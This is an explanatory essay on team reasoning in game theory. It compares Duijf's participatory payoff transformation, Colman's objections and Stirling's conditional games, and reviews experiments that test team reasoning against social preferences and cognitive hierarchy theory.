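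Evolution without reasoning can also fail to reach the better outcome in Hi-Lo. If players meet at random and fewer than a third of them play Hi, those who play Lo earn more, so Hi dies out even though everyone would be better off if they all played it.

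## Whether a payoff transformation can reproduce team reasoning

Cooperation alone is weak evidence of team reasoning, since wolves can hunt bison together without thinking as "we". Defenders of team reasoning rely more on Hi-Lo, because they believe no credible payoff transformation can explain why people choose Hi. The impossibility theorems in Duijf's *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* partly support them by ruling out explanations based on the usual concerns for equality, other people and reciprocity. But Duijf also constructs a less common transformation that makes Hi the only choice.

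### Caring about what one takes part in

Duijf's idea is that people care about the group actions they take part in, as well as about what they receive. He calls this a participatory motivation and writes it as

utility = γ × own material payoff + δ × best group payoff still possible given one's own action

where γ and δ are weights of zero or more. The second term ignores what the partner actually does. If a player chooses Hi in Hi-Lo, the best result still open to the pair is 2 each, and if she chooses Lo it is 1 each. Taking the amount each player receives as the group payoff, her utilities are:

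| Her utility in Hi-Lo | Partner chooses Hi | Partner chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Hi | 2γ + 2δ | 2δ |
| Lo | δ | γ + δ |

Hi is always the better reply to Hi. It is also the better reply to Lo if 2δ is greater than γ + δ, which simplifies to δ being greater than γ. In that case, Hi is dominant for both players and (Hi, Hi) is the only equilibrium. This proves Duijf's Theorem 4, which states that some payoff transformation has this effect. The regress does not arise, because neither player needs to know what the other expects.

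A δ smaller than γ still lowers how likely a partner must be to choose Hi before a player should choose it too. This threshold falls from one third to (1 − δ/γ)/3, which is one sixth when δ is half of γ and zero when they are equal.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duijf uses the sum of the two payoffs as the group payoff. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 used so far, the total can be as high as 6 if a player cooperates, but no higher than 5 (from exploiting her partner) if she defects.

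| Her utility in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3γ + 6δ | γ + 6δ |
| Defect | 4γ + 5δ | 2γ + 5δ |

Whatever her partner does, she gains γ and loses δ by defecting, so she cooperates if δ is greater than γ. In Duijf's own example, a lone cooperator gets 0 and joint defectors get 1 each. This lowers the highest total possible after she defects to 4, so she cooperates if 2δ is greater than γ.

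Hi-Lo and this Prisoner's Dilemma have the same threshold partly by coincidence. The group payoff is the amount each player gets in Hi-Lo, but the sum of both players' payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Using the sum in both games would halve the δ that Hi-Lo requires, and using the average in both would double the δ that the Prisoner's Dilemma requires. An estimate of somebody's δ therefore means little without the scale of the group payoff. Duijf offers the sum only as a working assumption.

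His Theorem 5 covers any game in which the group includes all the players and has a single best combination of actions, A:

1. Set γ to zero and δ above zero, so that a player cares only about the best result still possible.
2. If she does her part in A, that result is A itself.
3. If she does anything else, A is out of reach, and every other combination is worse for the group.
4. Doing her part in A is therefore dominant, and the same is true of everyone else, so A is the only equilibrium.

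In all these games, individuals who choose best replies under participatory payoffs do exactly what team reasoners do. Conversely, any payoff transformation can be written as team reasoning in which each player is a team of one, though Duijf admits that calling this an agency transformation is a stretch.

Both theories have trouble when several combinations are equally good. *Beyond team-directed reasoning* (Duijf 2017) had already argued that team reasoning can fail to guarantee cooperation where individuals with pro-group intentions succeed. For example, suppose two flatmates are both content as long as at least one of them locks the front door. If each follows a plan in which the other locks it, nobody does. A benefactor locks the door, since doing so can't hurt and may help. In Duijf's formula, the participatory term is the same for locking and not locking, so a player with γ = 0 has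 no preference. Any positive γ solves the problem, because locking the door is then the best reply to a flatmate who leaves it unlocked.

### Colman's reply

In *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation* (2022, in print 2024), Colman accepts Duijf's mathematics but not his interpretation. He finds the motivation this gives players odd. If γ = 0 and δ = 1, a player who chooses Hi while her partner chooses Lo has a utility of 2, but if they swap choices her utility is 1, although both players receive nothing either way. Duijf explains that she sees herself as having taken part in (Hi, Hi) in the first case and in (Lo, Lo) in the second, but Colman asks why anyone would think like that.

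This seems too harsh. Someone who did her part and was let down may well feel better about the result than someone who let her partner down. Duijf points out that Rabin's players also care about what the other person could have done. It is less natural for her satisfaction to stay the same whatever her partner does.

Colman's main argument is that reproducing a theory's predictions is too easy to show anything. Take any theory that predicts a particular combination of actions in a game. Pay every player 1 if they all play that combination, and 0 otherwise. Colman's theorem states that players who maximise these payoffs individually will play it. For team reasoning in Hi-Lo, the table is:

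| Colman's payoffs | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Hi | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Lo | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The same method would work for a theory that predicted Lo or one that predicted a mismatch. Colman argues that every theory has a payoff transformation to match it, so we can't learn what team reasoning is from the fact that it has one.

The proof contains a mistake, however. Colman says that (Hi, Hi) is the only Nash equilibrium of this table, but (Lo, Lo) is one too. A player whose partner chooses Lo gets 0 from either action, so neither player can gain by switching, which is all a Nash equilibrium requires. Hi is only weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than Lo and sometimes better. The problem grows with more players. If ten people have two actions each, 1,014 of the 1,024 combinations are equilibria. These are the predicted combination and every one in which at least two people depart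 from it.

One remedy is to assume that players avoid weakly dominated actions, which is reasonable but goes beyond choosing best replies. A simpler remedy is to change the payoffs so that each player gets 1 for doing her own part and 0 for anything else, whatever the others do. Her part is then strictly dominant, and the predicted combination is the only equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, these are Duijf's payoffs with γ = 0 and δ = 1, each lowered by 1, which does not affect how anyone plays.

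Colman's general point therefore holds, but his claim to have found a more natural motivation fails. His original players want (Hi, Hi) and regard every other outcome as equally bad. The repaired payoffs reward a player for choosing Hi even when her partner chooses Lo, which is much the same attitude he found so odd in Duijf's players.

Team reasoning is also open to the objection that it is too flexible. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) points out that some group objective can justify any Pareto-optimal combination, meaning one where no alternative would make a player better off without making another worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes both outcomes in which one player exploits the other. In Hi-Lo, however, only (Hi, Hi) is Pareto-optimal. Team reasoning therefore predicts (Hi, Hi) as long as the group prefers what is better for everyone,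 while payoff transformations without such a restriction can predict any outcome.

Colman has two further objections. One resembles Binmore's argument that if the numbers in Hi-Lo are already utilities, there is nothing left to transform, and changing them produces a different game. Duijf could reply that he starts from material payoffs, as Fehr and Schmidt do. This is a fair defence of his theory as an account of what people do, but it works less well as a defence of the theory as an account of why choosing Hi is rational. Two people who care only about how much they both receive still have the utilities of Hi-Lo, and most of us think that they should choose Hi too. Duijf's players have a reason to choose Hi that these two people lack.

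The remaining objection is that Duijf leaves out the change of agent. Colman says that an argument about what I should do to achieve my aims can't be equivalent to an argument about what we should do to achieve ours. This is true of the reasoning, but Duijf's result concerns the actions it recommends. He accepts that team reasoning might differ in beliefs, feelings or modes of thought, and says that testing this would require a reliable way to find out how people reason. He also says he isn't trying to make team reasoning superfluous. Duijf does not seem to have published a reply to Colman. Their disagreement is mostly about what it takes to view one theory as another.

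### When the game or the partner changes

Someone has to find the group's best plan before anyone can write down participatory payoffs. To calculate the δ term, a player finds the best combination that includes Hi and the best one that includes Lo, then compares them. She has then found the best combination overall, which is the main step in team reasoning. Colman calls the formula a roundabout way of "reverse-engineering" the team's solution. Duijf leaves open whether his players do without collective reasoning, since determining the group payoffs may itself require team reasoning.

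Someone other than the player can do the team reasoning. A coach could work out that Winks should pass left and train him to take pride in doing so. Winks would then act as an individual, on payoffs that contain the result of the coach's team reasoning. A learner can also acquire such payoffs from experience, as some learning algorithms do by rating each action by the best result it has ever produced.

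A fixed table of payoffs can match team reasoning in one game but not in the next, while a formula that produces a new table for each game can match it in more games. Suppose the weaker defender moves from the left to the right. A player who works out the best plan afresh, whether by team reasoning or with Duijf's formula, now passes right. A player who has only learned to value passing left keeps passing left until his payoffs change.

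Duijf's formula also differs from team reasoning when γ is above zero, because it trades self-interest off against participation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with γ = 1 and δ = 1.5 who faces a cooperator gets 3 + 9 = 12 from cooperating and 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 from defecting, so she cooperates. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 4 to 4.5, defecting gives her 4.5 + 8.25 = 12.75, so she defects, and she would also defect against a defector. A team reasoner who maximises the total still cooperates, because joint cooperation produces 6 and exploitation only 5.5. This difference would be hard to test in practice, since a larger temptation to defect may also make people less likely to reason as a team, as it does in Smerilli's model.

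Unreliable partners are a bigger problem for the formula. When Winks and Kane go right (Lo) out of habit unless they are thinking as a pair, Hi is the best plan only if ω is above two thirds. But participatory players with γ = 0 choose Hi at any ω, because the formula depends only on the best result still possible, not on its probability.

No other fixed table would fully solve this, as long as its entries depend only on the two players' actions:

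1. Suppose both players will choose Lo whether or not they are thinking as a pair.
2. Each then faces a partner who is certain to choose Lo, so her best reply is the same at every ω.
3. If that reply is Hi, she departs from the Lo plan even when ω is low and the plan is best for the pair.
4. If Lo is a best reply, the Lo plan remains an equilibrium even when ω is high and Hi would be better.

A payoff transformation could reproduce circumspect team reasoning only if the payoffs changed with ω or depended on why the partner chose Lo. Colman's method can supply suitable payoffs for each value of ω, but only after somebody has worked out what the team should do.

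A payoff theory could predict the same choices as team reasoning and still be wrong about what the players believe. Duijf mentions Sugden's paradox of trust, in which an investor can give up one unit to create five, and a trustee then decides how to divide the proceeds. If both players know that the trustee will return enough to make the investment worthwhile, investing no longer looks like a kindness, so a trustee who acts out of reciprocity has nothing to reciprocate. But in practice, people who trust each other may well know what the other will do.

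### Conditional game theory

Wynn Stirling's 2012 theory of conditional games falls between the two models. Ordinary game theory gives each player a fixed ranking of outcomes. In a conditional game, as Stirling and Felin (2013) explain in *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence*, a player's ranking can depend on how other players rank them. Hofmeyr and Ross (2019), in *Team agency and conditional games*, give the example of a company board considering a hostile takeover. If the chair sends out the analysis in advance, the directors may arrive with settled views, but if they see it only at the meeting, they can watch one another and adjust their preferences as they form them.

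Hofmeyr and Ross want a theory in which people can act for a group without having to reason about it. They note that children as young as 14 months join in other people's projects without being promised a reward, which suggests that deliberation isn't always necessary.

Stirling rescales utilities so that they add up to one, which allows him to combine them by the rules of probability. In Hi-Lo, this works as follows:

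1. The row player's payoffs of 2 for (Hi, Hi) and 1 for (Lo, Lo) become 2/3 and 1/3. Mismatches stay at 0.
2. The column player's preferences depend on hers. If she favours (Hi, Hi), he puts all his weight on it, and likewise for (Lo, Lo).
3. Multiplying her weights by his gives 2/3 to both favouring (Hi, Hi) and 1/3 to both favouring (Lo, Lo).
4. These products give the group a welfare of 2/3 at (Hi, Hi), 1/3 at (Lo, Lo) and 0 at a mismatch.
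5. Each player's own welfare from an action is the sum of the group's welfare over everything the partner might do. It is 2/3 for Hi and 1/3 for Lo.

Stirling calls (Hi, Hi) a consensus choice because it is best for the group and each player's part in it is also best by her own welfare measure. Hofmeyr and Ross conclude that the theory passes Bacharach's test of explaining Hi. But social influence leaves the players' payoffs in the same proportions as before, and both equilibria remain, as Hofmeyr and Ross acknowledge. The theory selects Hi only if players also aim for the consensus choice, and this principle works much like Harsanyi and Selten's payoff dominance.

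Influence makes more difference in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Hofmeyr and Ross's example, the row player puts a weight of 0.6 on joint cooperation and 0.3 on exploiting her partner, while the column player's weights are the other way round. He adopts her preference if she favours joint cooperation, but uses his own weights if she favours exploiting him. His utility from joint cooperation becomes 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.69, and from exploiting her 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. He now prefers to cooperate if she does, so joint cooperation is an equilibrium, as is joint defection. This depends on the row player preferring joint cooperation to exploiting him from the start. If she had the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, rescaled so that the worst is 0, she would put 1/2 on exploiting him and only 1/3 on joint cooperation, and she would defect.

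In *Coordinated Reasoning and Augmented Individualism*, Stirling and Tummolini (2018) argue that a theory can describe group-level coordination without giving the group its own preferences. In *Coordinated Rational Choice*, Tummolini and Stirling add that individuals' preferences are a sufficient basis for such coordination, provided that those preferences can be conditional. Only individuals have preferences on this account, but they can still take the group's welfare into account.

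But it doesn't always produce the best joint plan, even when the players' interests coincide. In Regan's game, each player gets 10 if both choose Hi, 6 if both choose Lo, 5 if only the row player chooses Hi, and 0 if only the column player does. Suppose the column player fully adopts whatever the row player favours. Before rescaling, the row player's welfare is 10 + 5 = 15 from Hi and 0 + 6 = 6 from Lo, while the column player's is 10 + 0 = 10 from Hi and 5 + 6 = 11 from Lo. Lo is better on the column player's own measure, but (Hi, Hi) is best on the group's, so there is no consensus choice. Duijf mentions a version of his formula that adds up the possible group payoffs instead of taking the best one. With γ = 0, the column player would choose Lo under that version for the same reason. Under Duijf's original formula, both players compare 10 with 6 and choose Hi, as team reasoners would.

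## Experiments that set team reasoning against social preferences

In most experiments on cooperation, a prosocial individual and a team reasoner would make the same choice. If both want the highest total payoff for the pair, their choices can differ only when the action that maximizes the total depends on what the partner chooses, as in Hi-Lo.

A useful experiment therefore needs games with this feature and a record of what players expect. Hi-Lo is a poor test, because selfish people who make a rough guess about their partner presumably choose Hi too.

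### Four stories about money

According to Colman and Gold, the 2008 study by Colman, Pulford and Rose was the first published experiment designed explicitly to test team reasoning. Every game in it had a single Nash equilibrium in its monetary payoffs, and another outcome that paid both players more. Selfish players who expect each other to be rational should reach the equilibrium, while team reasoners should aim for the better outcome.

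Colman and colleagues recruited 81 people, mostly undergraduates, through the University of Leicester. Each played anonymously with somebody else in the room. In the first experiment they read four short stories and chose one of five options in each. In "Fund-raising", the player and her best friend spend an hour collecting for charity:

| Option | You raise | Friend raises | Motive it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
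| A | £1 | £7 | Altruism |
| B | £3 | £3 | Equality |
| C | £5 | £6 | Highest total |
| D | £6 | £4 | Own payoff |
| E | £4 | £1 | Competition |

The charity was fictional, but the experimenters paid players real money for one story picked at random. A player's payoff was the amount she assigned to herself plus the amount her partner assigned to her. If both players chose C, each would get £11, and if both chose D, each would get £10. D is dominant in money because it gives the chooser the most she can assign to herself.

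"GM site" was about collecting money for a campaign against genetically modified crops. The other two stories, "Prize draw" and "Poker", were about winning money for oneself. Colman and colleagues expected the good causes to encourage collective thinking and the gambling stories to encourage individual thinking. The last column below, calculated from their payoffs, gives the weight on the partner's payoff, out of a total of one, above which a player should prefer C to D.

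| Story | Chose C | Chose D | Chose another option | Weight needed for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund-raising | 59% | 35% | 6% | 1/3 |
| GM site | 49% | 36% | 15% | 2/5 |
| Prize draw | 23% | 54% | 22% | 1/5 |
| Poker | 22% | 59% | 19% | 1/4 |

In *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, Sugden (2008) objects that the games in this experiment can't separate team reasoning from a prosocial orientation because they are "decomposable", meaning that each option adds fixed amounts to the two players' payoffs. He is right. Switching from D to C in "Fund-raising" costs a player £1 and gives her partner £2 whatever the partner does, so someone who wants the highest total chooses C without considering her partner's choice.

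The results do count against one kind of social preference, though, in which a person puts a fixed weight on the partner's payoff. In "Prize draw", set at a school fete, switching from D to C costs the player £1 and gives the partner £4, the best ratio in the four stories. Anyone with a fixed weight who chose C in "Fund-raising" should have chosen C here too, or the even more generous A. But only one player chose A, and the share choosing C fell by more than half. The 59 per cent who chose C in "Fund-raising" happens to match the share of people whom Murphy and colleagues class as prosocial, but a stable trait can't explain why the share was so much lower in "Prize draw".

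The story could have changed how players saw the problem, as in Bacharach's theory of frames, or how much they cared about the other person. Colman and Gold point out that Messick and McClintock originally treated social value orientation as a state that an experimenter could alter, for example by calling the other player a "partner" or an "opponent". The first experiment does not rule out a payoff transformation of that sort.

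### Five games without a story

The same 81 people then played five abstract games for real money, with three options in each game. The players' total payoff was highest if both chose C, but the only equilibrium in money payoffs was for both to choose E.

| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | C-choosers who expected C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | 88% |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | 78% |
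| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | 76% |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | 81% |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | 80% |

More than half of the players chose C in every game, although in Games 2 and 5 its lead over E was not statistically significant. A selfish player who expects her partner to choose C should never choose C herself in these games, because another option always gives her a higher payoff. Colman and colleagues infer that most of the C-choosers deliberately tried to maximise the pair's payoff rather than their own.

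That inference rules out selfish players with those expectations, but not individuals who care about the total. In *Collective rationality*, Van Lange (2008) agrees that people ask what "we" want, but sees this as consistent with his integrative model, which weights a player's own payoff, the other's payoff and equality. He argues that the model can account for the findings.

Game 3 is a good place to check. Each cell below gives the two payoffs in pounds and, in brackets, their total:

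| Game 3 | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9, 9 (18) | 7, 10 (17) | 7, 5 (12) |
| D | 10, 7 (17) | 7, 7 (14) | 6, 9 (15) |
| E | 5, 7 (12) | 9, 6 (15) | 8, 8 (16) |

If both players maximise the total payoff, both choosing C is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing E. Such a player should choose C if they expect the other to choose C (for a total of 18 rather than 17 or 12), and E if they expect E (16 rather than 15 or 12). The payoff transformation has turned a game with one equilibrium into a game much like Hi-Lo, with D as an extra option.

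The data don't separate the theories, although this kind of game could. Of the 81 players, 45 chose C, and 34 of those expected their partner to choose C as well. Each of the 34 could have expected to earn a pound more by choosing D, so she wasn't maximising her own money. But a benefactor with the same expectation would also have chosen C. For any of the other 11 who expected D, C was still the best choice for the total payoff (17 rather than 14 or 15). Only a player who chose C while expecting E would have acted unlike a benefactor, and Colman and colleagues don't report how many did.

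Game 4 can't separate the theories. If players care only about the sum of their payoffs, C is strictly dominant. It gives a total of 16 against C, 15 against D and 14 against E, and every other option gives less in each case. A simple concern for the total therefore explains the most impressive result, 86 per cent choosing C, more easily than it explains the results of the other games.

Concern for equality is a problem for Van Lange's model in some of the other games. In Games 2 and 5, if a player's partner chooses E, their payoffs total 14 whether she chooses C or E. Choosing C splits the total 5 and 9, while choosing E splits it 7 and 7, so even a slight dislike of inequality makes her prefer E. The model then allows both players to choose C or both to choose E.

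In their reply, *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) contend that standard payoff transformations can explain the findings only if players always reason nonstrategically, without considering what others will choose. This claim is too strong, because a benefactor in Game 3 can think carefully about her partner, expect C and choose C. Her preferences give her no reason to expect C, but team reasoning does if she thinks her partner is a team reasoner too. The experiment didn't test this difference, because it recorded what players expected but not why.

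Colman and Gold later wrote that a cooperative orientation can't by itself explain cooperation in social dilemmas either, but their own Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore raises the total payoff from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects. A player who maximises the total will cooperate in either case, so she has no coordination problem to solve.

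### Selfish players who choose C

Other commentators thought that choices in the abstract games might not require any concern for the pair. *Methodological individualism in experimental games* (Krueger, 2008) explains them by evidential reasoning. People tend to expect others to do as they do, so a player treats her own choice as evidence about her partner's. She thinks that if she chooses C, her partner probably will too, though she doesn't believe her choice causes her partner's.

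How strong this expectation has to be depends on the game. Suppose a selfish player thinks that her partner will match her choice with probability q, and otherwise make either of the other two choices with equal probability. In Game 3, her expected payoff is 7 + 2q from C, 8 − q from D and 7 + q from E, so C is best if q is above one third, the probability of a match if her partner chooses at random. In Game 5, C is best only if q is above three quarters. About four fifths of the players who chose C in Game 5 expected their partner to choose C, which fits Krueger's account as well as it fits team reasoning.

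Colman and colleagues answer that evidential reasoning fails in simple games where the best joint plan gives the players different actions. If two people can lift a table only from opposite ends, it doesn't help for each to expect the other to choose the same end. Krueger could reply that people project a willingness to do their part, but they would first have to work out what the parts are, which is most of team reasoning. This is a good objection to evidential reasoning as a general theory, but it doesn't show which theory explains the 2008 results, because all five games were symmetric and their best outcomes had both players choosing C.

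(Krueger also doubts that payoff transformations can make cooperation dominant, on the grounds that people would have to care more about others than about themselves. But a weight of just over one third was enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.)

In Sugden's interpretation, some players were team reasoners and others followed cognitive hierarchy theory, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think about their partners. The simplest such player assumes that her partner chooses at random, and picks the option that pays her the most on average. In Game 1 she chooses D, which averages £7, compared with £6.67 for E and £6 for C. She chooses E in Games 2 and 5 and C in Game 4, while C and D tie in Game 3. In all four games where many people rejected C, the most popular alternative was the one this player would choose or, in Game 3, one of the two that tie.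 In Game 4 both she and the team reasoners choose C, which may be why so many participants chose it. Colman and colleagues accept that some of their participants seem to have ignored what the others would do.

A mixture of this kind seems to explain the second experiment best, although a mixture of benefactors who expected C and players who guessed at random would produce much the same percentages.

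### Varying the payoffs

In 2012 the economist David Butler tested Bacharach's model by varying the payoffs across many games and checking whether cooperation changed as the model predicted. As Colman and Gold report, his first experiment used 25 two-by-two games, including Stag Hunts, Prisoner's Dilemmas and games of Chicken. In Chicken, each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither does. The second experiment used 20 Prisoner's Dilemmas and 20 games of Chicken. Butler calculated a value of ω for each game, assuming that the two players' payoffs can be added together, and compared it with the share of players who made the team-reasoning choice.

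The choices were broadly consistent with team reasoning, but according to Colman and Gold, ω did not predict the shares as it should under Bacharach's model. It is hard to tell why, because team reasoners who seek mutual advantage instead of the highest total would not follow Butler's calculation, and neither would players who misjudge how many others identify with the pair.

The broad agreement with team reasoning is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that cooperating costs a player c and gives her partner b, whatever the partner does. An individual who puts weight w on her partner's payoff and 1 − w on her own cooperates when w is above c/(b + c). If weights vary from person to person, fewer people cooperate as c rises and more do as b rises. Circumspect team reasoning also tends to favour cooperation when there is more to gain from it, so a trend in that direction doesn't distinguish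 team reasoning from social preferences. Karpus and Gold note that even a simple correlation between the two players' payoffs predicts cooperation in some two-by-two games, without any theory of how the players reason.

In 2017 Briony Pulford, Colman and two colleagues tested six theories of cooperation in the Centipede game. Two players take turns, and at each turn a player either cooperates by letting the game continue or defects by ending it in her own favour. The researchers designed four versions with different payoffs, plus one in which the players chose without taking turns, so that each theory predicted a different pattern across the versions. Colman and Gold report that the results decisively refuted four of the theories, but not team reasoning or fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people decide more on the gist of a situation than on its exact numbers.

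This is better evidence than a high rate of cooperation in one game, because the theories had to predict several results at once. But games in which players take turns are badly suited to separating team reasoners from benefactors who know each other's aims, because taking turns removes the coordination problem that makes Hi-Lo informative. The player with the last move picks the ending with the higher total payoff. The player before her can foresee this and also picks the move that leads to the higher total, and so on back to the first move. The benefactors therefore reach the best ending as reliably as a team would.

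### Group membership and what partners know

Researchers can change whether people see themselves as a group instead of changing the payoffs. Colman and Gold mention a very simple way to do this, which is to tell a group of women that the study compares men's behaviour with women's. Manipulations of this kind can raise cooperation substantially, but they could work by changing people's preferences, their expectations, or whether the individual or the group is the unit that decides. Colman and colleagues cite three 1999 experiments by David De Cremer and Mark Van Vugt that, taken at face value, point to a payoff transformation. The experiments suggested that group identity makes people value the collective good more, but doesn't make them trust one another more.

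In *Group membership, team preferences, and expectations*, Guala, Mittone and Ploner (2013) used a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two possible actions. They separately varied what a player knew about her partner's group membership and what her partner knew about hers. Shared membership consistently raised cooperation only when it was common knowledge. When only one player knew about it, the effect was inconsistent. They also tried three ways of creating groups, one of which failed to produce any group identity.

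If belonging to the same group raised the weight a player puts on her partner's payoff, her private knowledge that they share a group should be enough to raise cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, a player with a large enough weight cooperates whether or not her partner knows that they share a group. The result therefore counts against a fixed weight for group members and fits Sugden's mutually assured team reasoning.

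It also fits other social preferences. An inequity-averse player in this dilemma cooperates only if she is fairly sure that her partner will. If he doesn't know that they belong to the same group, she has less reason to expect him to cooperate. Rabin's reciprocal players are in a similar position when the stakes are low.

An experiment can remove expectations altogether by letting only one person decide. Guala and Filippin (2017), in *The Effect of Group Identity on Distributive Choice*, used small dictator games, in which one player chooses between ways of dividing money and the other has no say. The influence of group identity varied unsystematically from one type of game to another, and no well-behaved preference function could describe it. This makes it hard to represent group identity as an extra term in a player's utility. The result also gives little support to team reasoning, since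 a dictator has nobody to coordinate with.

*Testing team reasoning* looked for a direct link between group identification and how people choose. Participants played pure coordination games, in which players gain only by matching, and rated how close they felt to their partners on the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, a standard measure that uses overlapping circles. Those who said they had tried to pick an option that stood out felt closer to their partners than those who said they had gone for the largest potential payoff.

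In a laboratory follow-up, people played with either friends or strangers. The link between closeness and team reasoning reappeared among strangers but not among friends, whose choices depended instead on what they expected their partners to do. A cluster analysis, which groups players by the similarity of their responses, classed 46.4 per cent of strangers as using a team-reasoning strategy but only 20.6 per cent of friends. People presumably care more about their friends than about strangers, so if team reasoning were just a matter of caring about the other person, it should have been more common among friends. The researchers suggest that friends may have used what they knew about each other to predict each other's choices.

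## Experiments that set team reasoning against predictions about the partner

In games such as Hi-Lo, both players always receive the same amount, so caring about the partner gives neither a new reason to choose one option over another. Experimenters who use these games can therefore set social preferences aside, but they still have to rule out a simpler alternative to team reasoning, in which each player guesses what the other will do and responds to that guess.

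### Two theories of guessing

Cognitive hierarchy theory, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, sorts players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player believes her partner is at level 0 and chooses the best reply to that. A level-2 player believes her partner is at level 0 or 1, and so on. In experiments, level 1 seems to be the most common, and few people go beyond level 2.

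In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player picks Hi by the even-odds argument, and players at higher levels pick Hi too. Colman's objection that a rational partner could follow the player's reasoning no longer applies, because a level-1 player doesn't think her partner is rational.

Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, find other faults with the theory. In Aumann's Stag Hunt, a player whose partner chooses at random gets an average payoff of 4.5 from hunting stag and 7.5 from hunting rabbit, so the theory predicts that everyone from level 1 up will hunt rabbit. Yet 79 per cent of players hunted stag in an experiment that Colman and Stirk published in 1998. The theory also assumes that every player above level 0 believes she thinks further ahead than her partner, but two such players paired together can't both be right.

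Their own theory is strong Stackelberg reasoning, named after an economist who modelled leaders and followers in 1934. A player chooses as though her partner could foresee her choice and would make his best reply to it. In Hi-Lo he would answer Hi with Hi, which gives her 2, and Lo with Lo, which gives her 1, so she picks Hi. In the Stag Hunt she compares 9 with 7 and hunts stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma he would defect whatever she did, so she defects. As a last step she checks that the two players' choices form a Nash equilibrium, and if they don't, the theory makes no prediction. (The word "strong" refers to how the theory handles ties. A partner with two equally good replies would be unpredictable, so it assumes that he cares at least slightly about her payoff and lets that decide.)

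Stackelberg reasoning keeps the individual as the decision-maker, which Colman and colleagues consider an advantage. Its weakness is that the player acts as if her partner could see her choice, though she knows he can't. When one outcome is better for both players than every other, Stackelberg reasoning and team reasoning both lead to it, so players' choices in Hi-Lo can't show which one they used.

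### Three tens and a nine

A game that Schelling described in 1960 separates team reasoning from at least the basic version of cognitive hierarchy theory. Four cards lie face up, showing prizes of 10, 10, 10 and 9. Each has a different pattern on the back, which the players can't see, and a computer shuffles the cards separately for each player. The two players win the prize only if they pick cards with the same pattern.

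A level-1 player has a one in four chance of matching a random partner, whichever card she picks. A ten is worth 2.5 on average and the nine 2.25, so she takes a ten. A level-2 player who expects her partner to take a ten also takes one, because it gives her a one in three chance of winning 10, while the nine would win her nothing.

A team reasoner looks for the best plan that both players can follow. "Both take the same ten" would be ideal, but nothing distinguishes one ten from another, so the pair can only plan for each to take some ten. They would then match one time in three and expect about 3.3. If both take the nine they get 9 for certain. The game is really a Hi-Lo game in which the nine is Hi. (Researchers have since given learning agents much the same problem, with levers instead of cards.)

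Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues found in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010) that the nine was the most common choice. This counts against the idea that most people reply to a partner who picks a card at random, but a small change makes the theory fit the result. If the level-0 player sees only two options, "a ten" and "the nine", and tosses a coin between them, a level-1 player expects ½ × 3.3, or about 1.7, from a ten and 4.5 from the nine, so she takes the nine. Michael Bacharach and Dale Stahl had proposed a theory of this kind in 2000. Krueger's evidential reasoner, who expects her partner to do as she does, would also take the nine.

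The same ambiguity affects other experiments. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) describes two studies in which players had to pick the same segment of a disc, and shading made one segment unique. People behaved in essentially the same way in both studies, but one group of researchers attributed this to a cognitive hierarchy and the other to team reasoning.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

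Level-0 players might choose whatever comes to mind first instead of choosing at random. Researchers can test this by finding out separately what comes to mind. In 1994 Mehta, Starmer and Sugden found that people trying to name the same whole number as a partner tended to say 1, although 1 was not the most common answer when people simply named any number.

Bardsley and colleagues compared people's choices in coordination games with what people picked freely and with what they guessed others would pick. If players coordinate by predicting their partners' first thoughts, the guesses and the coordinated choices should agree, but in some games they did not. When the options were Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, most people trying to coordinate chose Ford, which stands out as the only ordinary brand among three luxury ones.

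Of the two experiments in Bardsley and colleagues' study, one strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. After also looking at questionnaires, they concluded that the way people reason depends on the context of the decision. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in both their tasks and their participants, so the conflicting results don't by themselves show which difference mattered.

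### Making a mismatch costly

Bardsley and Ule wanted a game in which redescribing the options couldn't make the results fit the theory that players reply to a random partner. They took one from the economist Herbert Gintis, who had suggested in 2003 that team reasoning would fail in it. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both win that amount, and if they differ, both lose the larger number.

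The best plan for the pair is obviously for both to pick 10. Against a random partner, though, 10 is a terrible choice:

| Number picked | Average result against a random partner |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.3 |
| 2 | −5.2 |
| 3 | −5.2 |
| 4 | −5.3 |
| 10 | −8.0 |

In the first experiment, 44 people in Amsterdam played this game twice, once with a partner who chose freely and once with a partner whose number a computer drew at random. The partner could win or lose money in both cases, so the only difference was how the partner's number was chosen. With a free partner, 64 per cent of participants picked 10 and 7 per cent picked 2 or 3. With a random partner, 14 per cent picked 10.

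The players responded poorly to the computer's random choices. Their most common choice was 1, which is never better than 2. So the scarcity of 2s and 3s with a free partner is weak evidence on its own that players didn't treat that partner as random. The fact that 68 per cent changed their number between the two conditions is much stronger evidence, because players who treated a free partner as random should have played the same way in both.

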